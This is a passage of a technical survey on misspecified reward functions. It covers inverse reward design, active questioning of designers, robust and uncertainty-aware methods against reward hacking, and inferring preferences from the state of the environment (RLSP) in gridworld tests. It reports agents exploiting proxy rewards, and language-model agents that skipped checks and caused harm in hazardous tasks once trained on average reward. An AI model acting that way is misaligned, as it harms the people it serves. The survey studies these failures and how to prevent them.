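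The training behaviour did best in the researchers' comparison. They attributed this to their test maps, which were similar enough to the training maps that the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expected the best choice to vary with the situation, so the method's designer still has to decide what counts as the safe default, much as the designer of an impact penalty has to choose a baseline.

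### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward is for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. They used randomly generated maps in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with two robots that used IRD and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of the normalising constant.

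One of the four conditions tested side effects and gave the robot a ready-made feature for each terrain, including lava. Another tested reward hacking and gave it two sensors, each with features for dirt, grass and target. The sensors agreed on every training map, but on the test maps lava registered as grass on the first and as a target on the second. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor would head for a lava cell if it was closer than the real target. IRD can't determine which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so a cautious robot prefers a cell that both sensors identify as a target.

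In the other two conditions, the robot observed each cell as 50 numbers instead of terrain features. The numbers were drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a value of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In the raw-observation condition, the proxy came from a linear regression trained on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains to predict these values from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gave each label its value.

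With terrain features, the IRD robots avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one, and they did about as well with raw observations. The result with raw observations is more interesting because none of the 50 numbers was labelled "lava". Lava cells produce combinations of numbers that never came up in training. A reward that penalizes those combinations would have led to the same training behaviour as Alice's reward, so IRD assigns it the same probability, and the worst-case planner avoids lava in case that reward is the true one.

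The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier gives each lava cell one of three labels, and a single "target" label is enough to attract a literal robot. If it chose labels at random on a map with five lava cells, it would call at least one of them a target 87 per cent of the time. IRD had a different difficulty because its candidate rewards were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, and a label is not a weighted sum. It had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. With raw observations the proxy was already linear, so finding a match was much easier.

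The score in these experiments counts only entries into lava, so a robot that never moved would have got a perfect score. The test maps also contained nothing both unfamiliar and good, so the experiments don't measure how much a robot loses by being cautious. They compared the cautious robot only with one that took its reward literally, not with one that had an impact penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two further limits. IRD can't find a reward that isn't among its candidates. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The method also assumes that the designer makes a simple kind of error, whereas real designers may make the same mistake systematically.

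### Asking the designer

The researchers expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key to handling misspecified objectives. Suppose the robot on the map with the lava shortcut can give up 1 point to learn the lava weight before it sets off. It will take the detour if the weight is −10 and the shortcut otherwise, for totals of −7, −2 and +8. The average is −0.3, which is better than −1 for driving straight through, so a robot that maximises expected reward should ask.

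A strict worst-case planner should not ask. Its worst case after asking is −7, while taking the detour without asking gives −6. It gives no weight to the chance of a favorable answer, so it never finds a question like this one worth asking.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* proposes asking the designer a series of questions instead of having them write a reward once. Its example is a program that buys flights for Alice. She wants a low price, but she would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She first gives price a weight of −1, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a weight of −5 for stops, the program picks the nonstop $7 flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, so the program buys a cheap red-eye from the next list of flights.

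Plain IRD can infer from her final reward only that the $7 flight was the best on the list, which would be true whether or not she minded red-eyes. To find out, the program has to learn how she ranks flights she wouldn't have chosen. So it offers her two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 red-eye and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, since the extra $2 is less than the $3 she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

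After each answer, the program updates its beliefs with the IRD formula, treating the rewards it offered as the only ones Alice could have written. The normalising constant is then easy to compute, because it has only one term per option in the question.

The program chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over true rewards of H(answer | true reward)

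H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the program thinks Alice is equally likely to give either of two answers, so the first term is 1 bit. If her answer depends entirely on what she wants, the second term is 0 and the question is worth 1 bit. If both rewards would lead the program to buy the same flight, she has to answer at random regardless of what she wants. The second term is then also 1 bit, so the question is worth 0 bits.

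The program can ask Alice to choose from a short list of complete reward functions. It can also let her set the weights of a few features while it holds the others fixed, for instance by moving sliders and watching how the behaviour changes.

The researchers tested the method on simulated lists of 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. They measured regret, the reward that the agent loses in new environments compared with the best possible plan. The agent planned for the average of its posterior instead of the worst case. In one experiment with randomly chosen questions, those with more options taught the agent more at first, but small questions overtook full IRD, in which the designer chooses from all possible proxies, after as few as five answers. This is because once the agent knows the best behaviour, another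 choice from the full set mostly confirms it, while a forced choice between two poor options still teaches it something.

Choosing questions by information gain again did better than choosing them at random. The method also worked when the true reward included interactions between features, as long as the agent allowed for such rewards. When the agent wrongly assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features, it became confident and performed badly.

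Alice was simulated throughout. Her answers came from the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 0.5, and the agent assumed the same formula and β. It therefore had a perfect model of how she makes mistakes, which no agent would have of a real person. The researchers left studies with real users for future work.

They also admit that the agent still can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. If the training map has no lava, two rewards that differ only in their lava weights produce the same behaviour, so a question comparing them has an information gain of 0 bits and the program has no reason to ask it. The researchers hoped to get around this by having the agent design the environments as well as the questions.

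### One reward for each environment

Another way to get more evidence is to have the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The researchers tested this on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the value of different terrains on five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person without coming too close to any of them. Every participant designed rewards twice, once with a separate reward for each environment and once with a single reward that had to suit all of them. On average, separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated designing them 84.6 per cent easier. In the grid study,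 the average ease rating was 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for a single reward.

Some of this improvement might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, the researchers also applied IRD-style inference to the single rewards. This reduced regret, as expected, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In further experiments on grid maps, the method's average gains were smaller, with time reduced by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. It helped most clearly when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With two terrains per map, both ways of working were easy, and with all five, the designer had to think about every trade-off on every map anyway. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

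The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. This was done to give everyone the same goal, and the researchers list it as a limitation. The study therefore shows that people can turn a known goal into weights more easily one environment at a time. It provides little evidence about whether they would notice something they had forgotten. In the robot-arm study, for example, distance from the vase was already one of the four sliders.

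### Caution without a model of the designer

Several methods from 2026 are cautious about a flawed reward without modelling how anyone came to write it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, some existing way of behaving that people consider acceptable. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that this policy encounters. The agent then plans for the worst of all the rewards that fit this description. Once both rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case for a new policy π works out as

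r·E[proxy] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the average proxy reward under π. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far π departs from the reference policy. For each action in each situation, one takes the ratio of how often the two policies choose it, subtracts 1 and squares the result, and then averages these squares over the behaviour of the reference policy.

For example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among three options with proxy rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A greedy policy, which always takes the best option, has an average proxy reward of 1.22 and a χ² of 2. A milder policy takes the best option two thirds of the time and the middle one otherwise. Its average is 0.82 and its χ² is 0.67, which is 0.82 squared, so its penalty is zero. If r is 0.9, the greedy policy has the better worst case, at 0.79 against 0.73. If r is 0.4, the milder policy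 does, at 0.33 against −0.16. An agent with a poor proxy should therefore optimize it only partially.

The formula puts no lower limit on the worst-case reward in situations that the reference policy never reaches, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there. Lava has the same status under IRD, except that IRD defines familiar situations by what the designer had in mind, while Liu and colleagues define them by what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues recognize that the unlimited worst case can make an agent too cautious. A variant of their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which rules out the most far-fetched possibilities. The variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward involved features that it had not included.

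In five test environments, including simulations of traffic control and a pandemic, both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. This is partly to be expected, since the new methods optimize the worst case. The scores also leave out any run that entered situations unknown to the reference policy, and those runs matter most for side effects. Users of either version must also choose r. Liu and colleagues used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, and they write that there is no principled way to find the best one.

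Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scales down an action's estimated value when there is disagreement about it. The score of an action is

μ / (1 + λ(α·σₘ + β·σₕ))

where μ is the average of several independently trained value estimates, σₘ is the disagreement among them, and σₕ is the disagreement among people who rate the action. The numbers λ, α and β set how much the disagreement counts. (This β has nothing to do with rationality.) With λ at 2 and the other two at 0.5, an action worth 4 points with disagreements of 1 and 3 would score only 0.8. Unlike a worst-case rule, this one can still choose an uncertain action if its estimated value is high enough.

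The main test was a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, which give a proxy reward but reduce the true one. Over the last 100 rounds of training, visits to the traps fell from 4,289.5 with a standard algorithm to 274 with the new method, a drop of 93.6 per cent. The proxy reward fell from about 166 to 1.23. Singha says this was intended, because most of the 166 came from the traps. On a smaller grid, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, which is still a net loss.

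Singha simulated three raters and built one of them to give erratic ratings in the traps, so disagreement among raters marked the traps from the outset. Even without the raters, the agent on the small grid visited the trap only 4 times, compared with about 16 for the standard algorithm and almost none for the full method. Singha keeps the raters because value estimates that all learn from the same wrong reward can come to agree on a wrong answer. Under IRD, by contrast, driving over lava repeatedly would not make the robot more certain that Alice approves of it. Singha's method assumes that people and estimates disagree most where the reward is most wrong, and a trap that they all misjudge in the same way would violate this assumption.

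### Caution that makes checking worthwhile

Between the average and the worst case there is a range of intermediate attitudes to risk. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, train language-model agents to maximise a quantity that covers this range:

−(1/k)·log( average of exp(−k·reward) )

When k is close to zero, this is nearly the average reward, and as k grows it approaches the worst case. In the lava example, the detour is worth −6. If k is 0.1, the shortcut is worth −4.1, so the robot takes it. If k is 0.3, the shortcut is worth −7.5, so the robot avoids it. Giving up 1 point to ask about the lava is then also worthwhile, because asking is worth −4.0. A moderately cautious agent can therefore have a reason to ask that a strict worst-case planner lacks.

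The agents in these experiments use software tools to carry out harmless requests, but occasionally a hidden hazard makes the direct approach destructive. They can avoid the damage by checking first or asking for permission, with a small penalty each time. In SafeTask, a set of 1,295 such tasks, the hazard is present in about one run in eight. Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6 per cent of the hazardous runs. Ordinary training on the average reward raised this to 99.7 per cent, because skipping the check usually earns more reward. Training with the cautious objective instead lowered it to 66.5 per cent, and the model still completed 99 per cent of the tasks without a hazard. On a second benchmark, the model caused harm in 31.2 per cent of hazardous runs before training, 86.3 per cent after ordinary training and 0 per cent after cautious training.

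The gains were uneven. The harm rate of another model, OLMo-3-7B, fell only from 84.8 to 81.6 per cent on SafeTask, and even the better result there left harm in two thirds of the hazardous runs. Dong and colleagues also tried multiplying the penalty for harm by four or eight under ordinary training, but this didn't solve the problem. That training method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so increasing the penalty beyond a certain point has hardly any effect.

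These agents know the reward but are unsure about the state of the world, and they can resolve that uncertainty by checking a file system. Alice's robot can see the lava but is unsure how she feels about it, which it can learn only from evidence about her.

### How much a safe reward would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a result about agents that maximise a fixed proxy with great skill. For such an agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

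(1/p)·D(V ‖ V₀)

Here V₀ is roughly the true value the agent would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to what people want, plus a margin for its variability. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and it roughly tracks the information needed to pick one out. The number p is the highest probability with which a skilled agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is one in a million, the proxy has to cover about a million safe outcomes, because the designer can't know in advance which of them will be possible.

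With V at 0.5, V₀ at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which is less data than a typical photograph contains. The researchers expect the bound to be far higher in realistic cases. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is general, but the claim that a safe proxy is out of reach depends on these estimates. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups.

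The proof assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, but under IRD the proxy depends on it. If the agent later works somewhere similar to Alice's training environment, her proxy contains information about exactly the outcomes the agent can reach. This advantage disappears in an entirely different environment. Caution alone wouldn't restore it, because in a predictable world a route's worst-case score is itself a fixed reward, so the theorem also applies to maximising that score.

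One remedy is to limit the agent's skill. The researchers prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting situation if the agent optimises it only gently and otherwise stays close to harmless default behaviour. Liu and colleagues' reference policy has a similar effect. But an agent that holds back also achieves less, so the researchers suggest that agents keep revising the proxy while they work. An agent could take feedback from the designer, ask her questions and learn what she wants directly from the environment.

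## Inferring preferences from the state the agent finds

An agent can learn about people's preferences from the state of its environment, because people have usually lived there for some time and shaped it through choices the agent never saw. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which infers a person's reward from a single observed state by considering the pasts that could have led to it.

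Alice doesn't have to do any extra work to provide this evidence, whereas other kinds can take a lot of work. According to AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward from people's comparisons of video clips takes 750 comparisons.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, illustrate the reasoning with a room whose floor is spotless. The people who live there can't want a dirty floor, or they would have made it dirty. They can't be indifferent either, because then somebody would have walked in with dirty shoes. So they must want it clean. In general, a state is evidence of a preference if it takes effort to reach or maintain. A dusty vase isn't evidence that Alice wants it dusty, because it would gather dust under almost any preference. The same reasoning can reveal tasks. Apples don't get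 into a basket by themselves, so a full basket beside an apple tree suggests that Alice wants apples picked.

This also helps explain why doing nothing often seems a safe default for a robot, although an impact penalty can discourage useful changes too. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a penalized robot asked for coffee might buy a cup of it rather than make one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker.

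### Four paths past a vase

Suppose Alice crosses a room once by one of four equally short paths, three of which break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a path at random, and the vase survives with probability 0.25. Now suppose that breaking it lowers her reward by 3 units. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the safe path has a weight of e⁰ = 1 and each of the others e⁻³, or about 0.05. The vase then survives with probability 1/(1 + 3e⁻³), or about 0.87.

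The robot arrives afterwards and finds the vase intact, which is about 3.5 times (0.87/0.25) as probable if Alice cares about the vase as if she doesn't. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. If the robot initially thought the two equally likely, it now believes there is a 78 per cent chance that she cares. It can also practically rule out that she wanted the vase broken, since if she had a reward of 3 for breaking it, the vase would have been intact less than 2 per cent of the time.

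| What happened before the robot arrived | Vase intact if she doesn't care | Vase intact if she cares | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| Five independent trips | 0.001 | 0.50 | 510 |
| One trip, and no path passes the vase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One trip, with an even chance that no path passed the vase | 0.625 | 0.935 | 1.5 |

After five trips the evidence is overwhelming, even though a careful Alice would also have broken the vase about half the time. The calculation assumes that she chooses afresh on every trip. If she picked a path once and stuck to it out of habit, the robot would learn no more from five trips than from one.

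If no path passes the vase, the vase survives regardless of what Alice wants, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences. In the last row of the table, the robot doesn't know whether Alice started at a door where she had to choose among the four paths or at one where the vase was never in her way. The evidence is weaker than if the robot were certain she started at the first door, but stronger than if it were certain she started at the second, with a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.

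### The probability of the observed state

In the general problem, Alice starts acting at time −T, where T is the number of steps (the horizon), and the robot observes the state s₀ at time 0. The robot knows which actions were available to Alice, which features make up her reward, and the dynamics (how each action changes the world). It also knows her starting state or has a probability for each possible one. It has to infer w, the list of weights on these features in her reward.

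Shah and colleagues model Alice with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. This is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to every step of a plan. In state s at time t, she takes action a with probability

π_t(a | s) = exp( Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) )

where Q_t(s, a) is the value to her of taking that action and then continuing in the same slightly random way until the robot arrives. V_t(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_t(s, a)) over all her actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has no separate β because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

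A possible past τ is a sequence of states and actions that ends in s₀. Its probability is that of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that Alice takes the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state:

p(τ | w) = p(start) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s′) · …

The robot doesn't know which past occurred, so it adds up the probabilities of all those that end in the state it sees:

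p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w)

In the example with one trip, this sum has one term for an intact vase and three for a broken one.

Jeon and colleagues instead treat the state as something Alice chose directly from all the states she could have left behind, and value each state at the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. In the vase example, if Alice cares, an intact vase is worth 0 and a broken one −3, so she picks the intact vase with probability 0.95. If she doesn't care, the probability is 0.5, which gives a ratio of only 1.9. The evidence is weaker than in RLSP because this version ignores how many paths lead to each state. An intact vase is stronger evidence that she cares when most of the possible paths would have broken it.

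Psychologists have used a very similar sum to describe how people interpret a scene. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people 23 simple room plans, each with a pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped. Participants judged which of three corners the person was heading for and, where there were several doors, which one the person had used. The model added up the possible walks through the crumbs, and its answers correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgments. People seem to find this kind of inference natural, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate their judgments would be in a real home, because the walkers were imaginary and the instructions said that they went straight to one goal.

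### Which way to move the weights

RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It starts with a guess and improves it in small steps by following the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the logarithm of p(s₀ | w) rises as that weight increases. Since p(s₀ | w) is a sum over pasts, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. The derivation then uses the rule that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

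∇ ln p(s₀ | w) = Σ ∇p(τ | w) / p(s₀ | w) = Σ [ p(τ | w) / p(s₀ | w) ] · ∇ ln p(τ | w)

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that τ happened, given the observed state and the current guess at Alice's weights. The last factor, ∇ ln p(τ | w), is the gradient that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched Alice do τ. RLSP therefore runs inverse reinforcement learning on every possible past and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that past.

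To find the gradient for one past, let F_t(s) be the feature totals that Alice can expect from state s at time t until the robot arrives. Only her choices depend on w, and the logarithm of each choice's probability is Q − V. The gradient of V is the average of the gradients of Q, weighted by how likely she is to take each action, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also derives. Following this through to the last step shows that the gradient of V_t(s) is F_t(s). Each step of a past therefore contributes

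f(s) + E[ F_t₊₁(s′) ] − F_t(s)

where f(s) lists the features of the current state and E is the average over the states that her action could lead to. The first two terms are the feature totals Alice could expect once she had chosen her action, and the last is what she could expect before choosing. If her choice lowers the expected number of broken vases, the gradient lowers the weight on broken vases.

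In the four-path example, suppose the weight on a broken vase starts at 0. Alice can expect 0.75 broken vases before she chooses a path and none after she chooses the safe one, so the gradient is −0.75 and the weight moves down. At a weight of −3, the gradient is only −0.13, because the model now predicts that she will nearly always avoid the vase. The gradient never reaches zero, since a stronger dislike always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. To stop the weight from falling forever, the method adds the gradient of the logarithm of a prior. Shah and colleagues used a normal (bell-shaped) prior. If it is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at −0.62 after one trip and at −1.73 after five.

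Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, describe the gradient as a move towards what the person "must have done" and away from what they would do if the current guess at their reward were correct. Suppose the guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Simulating backwards from an intact vase can produce only pasts in which it stays intact. In forward simulations from the start of those pasts, Alice breaks it. The difference between the backward and forward simulations lowers the guessed reward for a broken vase.

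Chance complicates this slightly. Suppose Alice has only two routes, a safe one and a wobbly one on which the vase breaks half the time, and the current guess is that she doesn't care about the vase, so she is equally likely to take either. The expected number of broken vases is 0.25 before she chooses and 0.5 if she takes the wobbly route, so that route contributes +0.25 to the gradient even if the vase survives. The safe route contributes −0.25. If the vase is intact, the probability that she took the safe route is ⅔, so the gradient is ⅔ × (−0.25) + ⅓ × 0.25, or about −0.08.

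A simpler formula compares the features that actually occurred with those Alice could have expected at the start. It would give −0.25 for both routes, so Alice would seem cautious even when she was only lucky. With many demonstrations the luck averages out, and Ziebart and colleagues' approximation relies on this. Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient because they had only a single state. The 2021 method, which works in larger environments, again drops the correction for luck because it takes a lot of computation and averages zero over random outcomes. Dropping it does no harm if actions have predictable results, but here it would triple the gradient.

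### Adding up the pasts

There are usually far too many pasts to list. If Alice can take five actions at each of 20 steps, she has about 95 trillion possible sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming, which breaks a long calculation into steps and reuses the results. Once two pasts have reached the same state at the same time, what can happen next is the same for both, so the program can merge them. For each guess at the weights, it does the following:

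1. It works backwards from time 0 to find Q, V and the probability of each action in every state at every step.
2. It works backwards again to find F. At time 0 this is just the features of the state. At each earlier step it is the features of the current state plus the average F of the states that may follow.
3. It works forwards from time −T to find the probability p_t(s) that Alice is in each state at each step.
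4. It works forwards once more to add up the gradient. A running total G starts at zero, and each step passes it on to the next state:

G_t₊₁(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π_t(a | s) · [ p_t(s) · g(s, a) + G_t(s) ]

The sum covers all the states and actions that can lead to s′, and g(s, a) is the single-step contribution defined above. The gradient is G₀(s₀) divided by p(s₀). With four paths and a weight of zero, G for an intact vase is 0.25 × (−0.75), or about −0.19. Dividing by the probability of 0.25 gives −0.75 again.

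The program then moves the weights a little in the direction of the gradient and repeats all four steps. In a world with 100 states, each pass covers 10,000 combinations of state, action and time, which is easy for a computer. However, the program must list every state, which is possible in a small gridworld but not in a real house.

RLSP produces a single best estimate of the weights. If no possible past comes near a vase, the prior leaves the vase's weight at zero, and the robot acts as though it had learned that Alice doesn't care about vases. Inverse reward design would keep a range of possible weights here, as would a slower algorithm that Shah and colleagues also describe. The slower algorithm uses the Metropolis algorithm to move between nearby sets of weights, scoring each set by p(s₀ | w) multiplied by its prior probability. The sets it visits form a sample from the posterior.

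This sampler avoids the troublesome normalising constant of inverse reward design because dynamic programming can compute p(s₀ | w) exactly. It is slow because it must solve another planning problem for every new set of weights. In early experiments it was also noisier than RLSP, and Shah and colleagues did not test it further. They used only the average of the sampled weights in those experiments, but they suggest that a robot could use the full posterior to plan cautiously, or to ask Alice about features whose weights are uncertain.

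*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state, favouring earlier states from which the person would probably have moved to the current one. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach it. Earlier researchers had simulated people forwards from possible starting points and discarded every path that missed the observed state, which took more than 300,000 paths per goal in a 7-by-7 grid. Working backwards gave inferences of comparable quality with 10 samples per goal.

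This method also drops two of RLSP's assumptions. RLSP needs a fixed horizon, and its results are sensitive to the value chosen, but Chandra and colleagues allow pasts of any length. They also assume that the observer is equally likely to come across the person at any point on the way to the goal, whereas RLSP assumes that the robot arrives just as Alice finishes. In one of their tests, somebody was spelling a word with letter blocks when a fire alarm went off, and the model inferred the word from the unfinished stacks. However, the method chooses from a list of possible goals and was designed to model human intuitions, so it doesn't produce the feature weights that a robot would need to avoid side effects.

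### Why the robot needs to know the dynamics and the features

A robot that doesn't know the dynamics can't tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. An intact vase is evidence of care only because vases break easily and don't mend themselves. Suppose the robot finds a neat pile of leaves in a corner of the yard. If Alice wants the pile, the probability of it being there is 0.95. If she doesn't care, the probability might be 0.01 in a sheltered yard, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95. But if the wind regularly blows leaves into that corner, the probability might be 0.9 even if she doesn't care, and the ratio is only about 1.06.

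People make similar allowances. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review research on how people interpret physical traces and report that even infants associate order with somebody having been there. But if a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, people are less inclined to infer that a person was involved, and in some cases the tendency reverses.

The dynamics also include what Alice was able to do. Lindner, Shah and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess reveals little about how clean he would like the room to be. Some things people want don't depend on their efforts. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP would not infer this because people didn't put it there.

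A robot can't learn the dynamics from the one state it observes. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that it could learn them while acting and gradually improve its simulations of the past. In their experiments, they gave the robot the correct dynamics.

The features serve a different purpose: they rule out explanations that fit the observed state but are of no use. If a reward could be any function of the state, it could give 1 point for s₀ and nothing for any other state. Somebody with that reward would have worked to bring about s₀, so it explains the observation very well. But it can't guide the robot, because taking one step across the room and smashing the vase would both move the world out of s₀ and score zero.

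A weighted sum of features can't single out one state so easily, because each weight applies in many states. For example, a room with 25 cells and three breakable vases has 200 states, counting where the robot stands and which vases are broken. An unrestricted reward needs a separate number for each state, while a reward based on the number of broken vases needs only one weight, and what the robot learns about that weight applies wherever it stands.

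Shah and colleagues wrote their features by hand, so they had already told the robot that broken vases might matter. RLSP only had to infer how much they mattered, and whether they were good or bad. Lindner, Shah and colleagues argue that a neural network couldn't discover the relevant features from the same gradient, because a single state contains too little information, and the network would probably learn to recognise s₀ and reward nothing else. They therefore learn the features separately, by training a network to compress and reconstruct many states of the environment, and use the observed state only to set the weights.

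## Tests in gridworlds and simulated robots

To test RLSP, Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds in which Alice has acted for a while before the robot arrives. The worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used for relative reachability contain no such person, so RLSP would have had nothing to infer there. In each world, the researchers fixed a true reward and gave the robot a specified reward, which usually omitted part of the true one. In the main comparison, the robot also knew the state in which Alice had started.

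RLSP inferred weights for Alice's reward from the state the robot found, and the robot then planned for a weighted sum of the inferred and specified rewards. Testing the inferred reward alone would have been uninteresting because it usually gives the observed state the highest score, so a robot that can stand still would do so.

Three other robots attempted the same tasks. The first optimized only the specified reward. The second was also penalized for changing features from their starting values, and the third for making states less reachable than they would have been if it had done nothing. The researchers tuned λ, which sets the trade-off with the task, separately for each method, so a poor choice of λ doesn't explain the failures.

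### Five small worlds

The first world is the room with the purple door and the forgotten vase. The features count broken vases and record whether somebody is standing on a carpet or at one of the doors. Alice has crossed the room and the vase is intact. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, and also a small positive weight on carpets, because most paths to the door that Alice reached cross one. She may not care about carpets, but the error does no harm here. The literal robot breaks the vase and the other three go around it, so this world doesn't distinguish RLSP from the penalties.

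The second world adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. It also adds features for a broken train and for each place the train could be, but the specified reward still depends only on the purple door. The robot finds the train and the vase intact, and RLSP infers negative weights for breaking either. It puts no weight on the train's location, since a preference about that wouldn't help explain what the robot found. The robot with the deviation penalty immediately steps on the train. Breaking the train where it stands changes only one feature from the starting state, whereas letting it move on changes two, one for its old location and one for its new one. Relative reachability avoids this mistake because a broken train can never run again.

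In the third world, the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no instructions. The world contains three apple trees and a basket holding two apples, and the robot knows that the basket was empty when Alice began. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket and not on the trees, so the robot continues harvesting. It also wrongly infers that she has a slight preference for carrying apples. The literal robot has no reason to prefer any action. A robot guided only by a penalty does best by leaving the apples alone, because a penalty can never give it a positive reward.

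The fourth world also has a train. This one can't break, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two spare batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train running. Nobody will replace a spare battery once it is used. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. In the easy version the robot is told about both, and in the hard version only about the door.

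The last world is another room with a vase. Alice walked from the bottom left corner to a black door. The vase is far from her route but in the way of a robot heading for the purple door. RLSP infers a weight of almost zero on broken vases, and the robot breaks the vase.

| Test | Literal reward | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
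| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apple collection | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

### A wanted change that looks like damage

Both penalties fail on the hard version of the battery task, and no value of λ would help relative reachability. Putting the last battery into the train is irreversible, so every state with a spare battery becomes unreachable and the robot is penalized for the loss. If the robot did nothing, the train would stop, so the baseline already contains a stopped train. Keeping the train running doesn't reduce the penalty, because the measure counts a gain in reachability as zero. Fetching the battery therefore brings a penalty and no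 benefit whenever λ is above zero. With λ at zero, the robot follows the specified reward literally, so it stays at the door and lets the train run down.

The deviation penalty applies to a stopped train, since the train was running at the start. But it also applies to a missing battery, so the robot would be exchanging one penalized change for another, and it would have to leave the door to do it.

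In the easy version, the task's reward gives the robot a reason to accept the penalty. Suppose a running train adds 1 point per step and a used battery subtracts λ points per step. The robot then delivers the battery if λ is below 1 and leaves it where it is if λ is above 1. This matches Shah and colleagues' finding that both penalties solved the easy version only at a low weight.

RLSP succeeds in both versions because it treats the missing battery as evidence of what Alice wants. She used up a battery and the train is running, so she probably wants it to run. The robot picks up the last battery, waits at the purple door and leaves only to make the delivery.

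However, RLSP also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes batteries, because in this world disliking batteries and wanting the train to run lead to nearly the same behaviour. The mistake makes no difference on this map, but in a house with a rubbish bin, a robot with the same reward weights would have a reason to throw spare batteries away.

### A vase that Alice never passed

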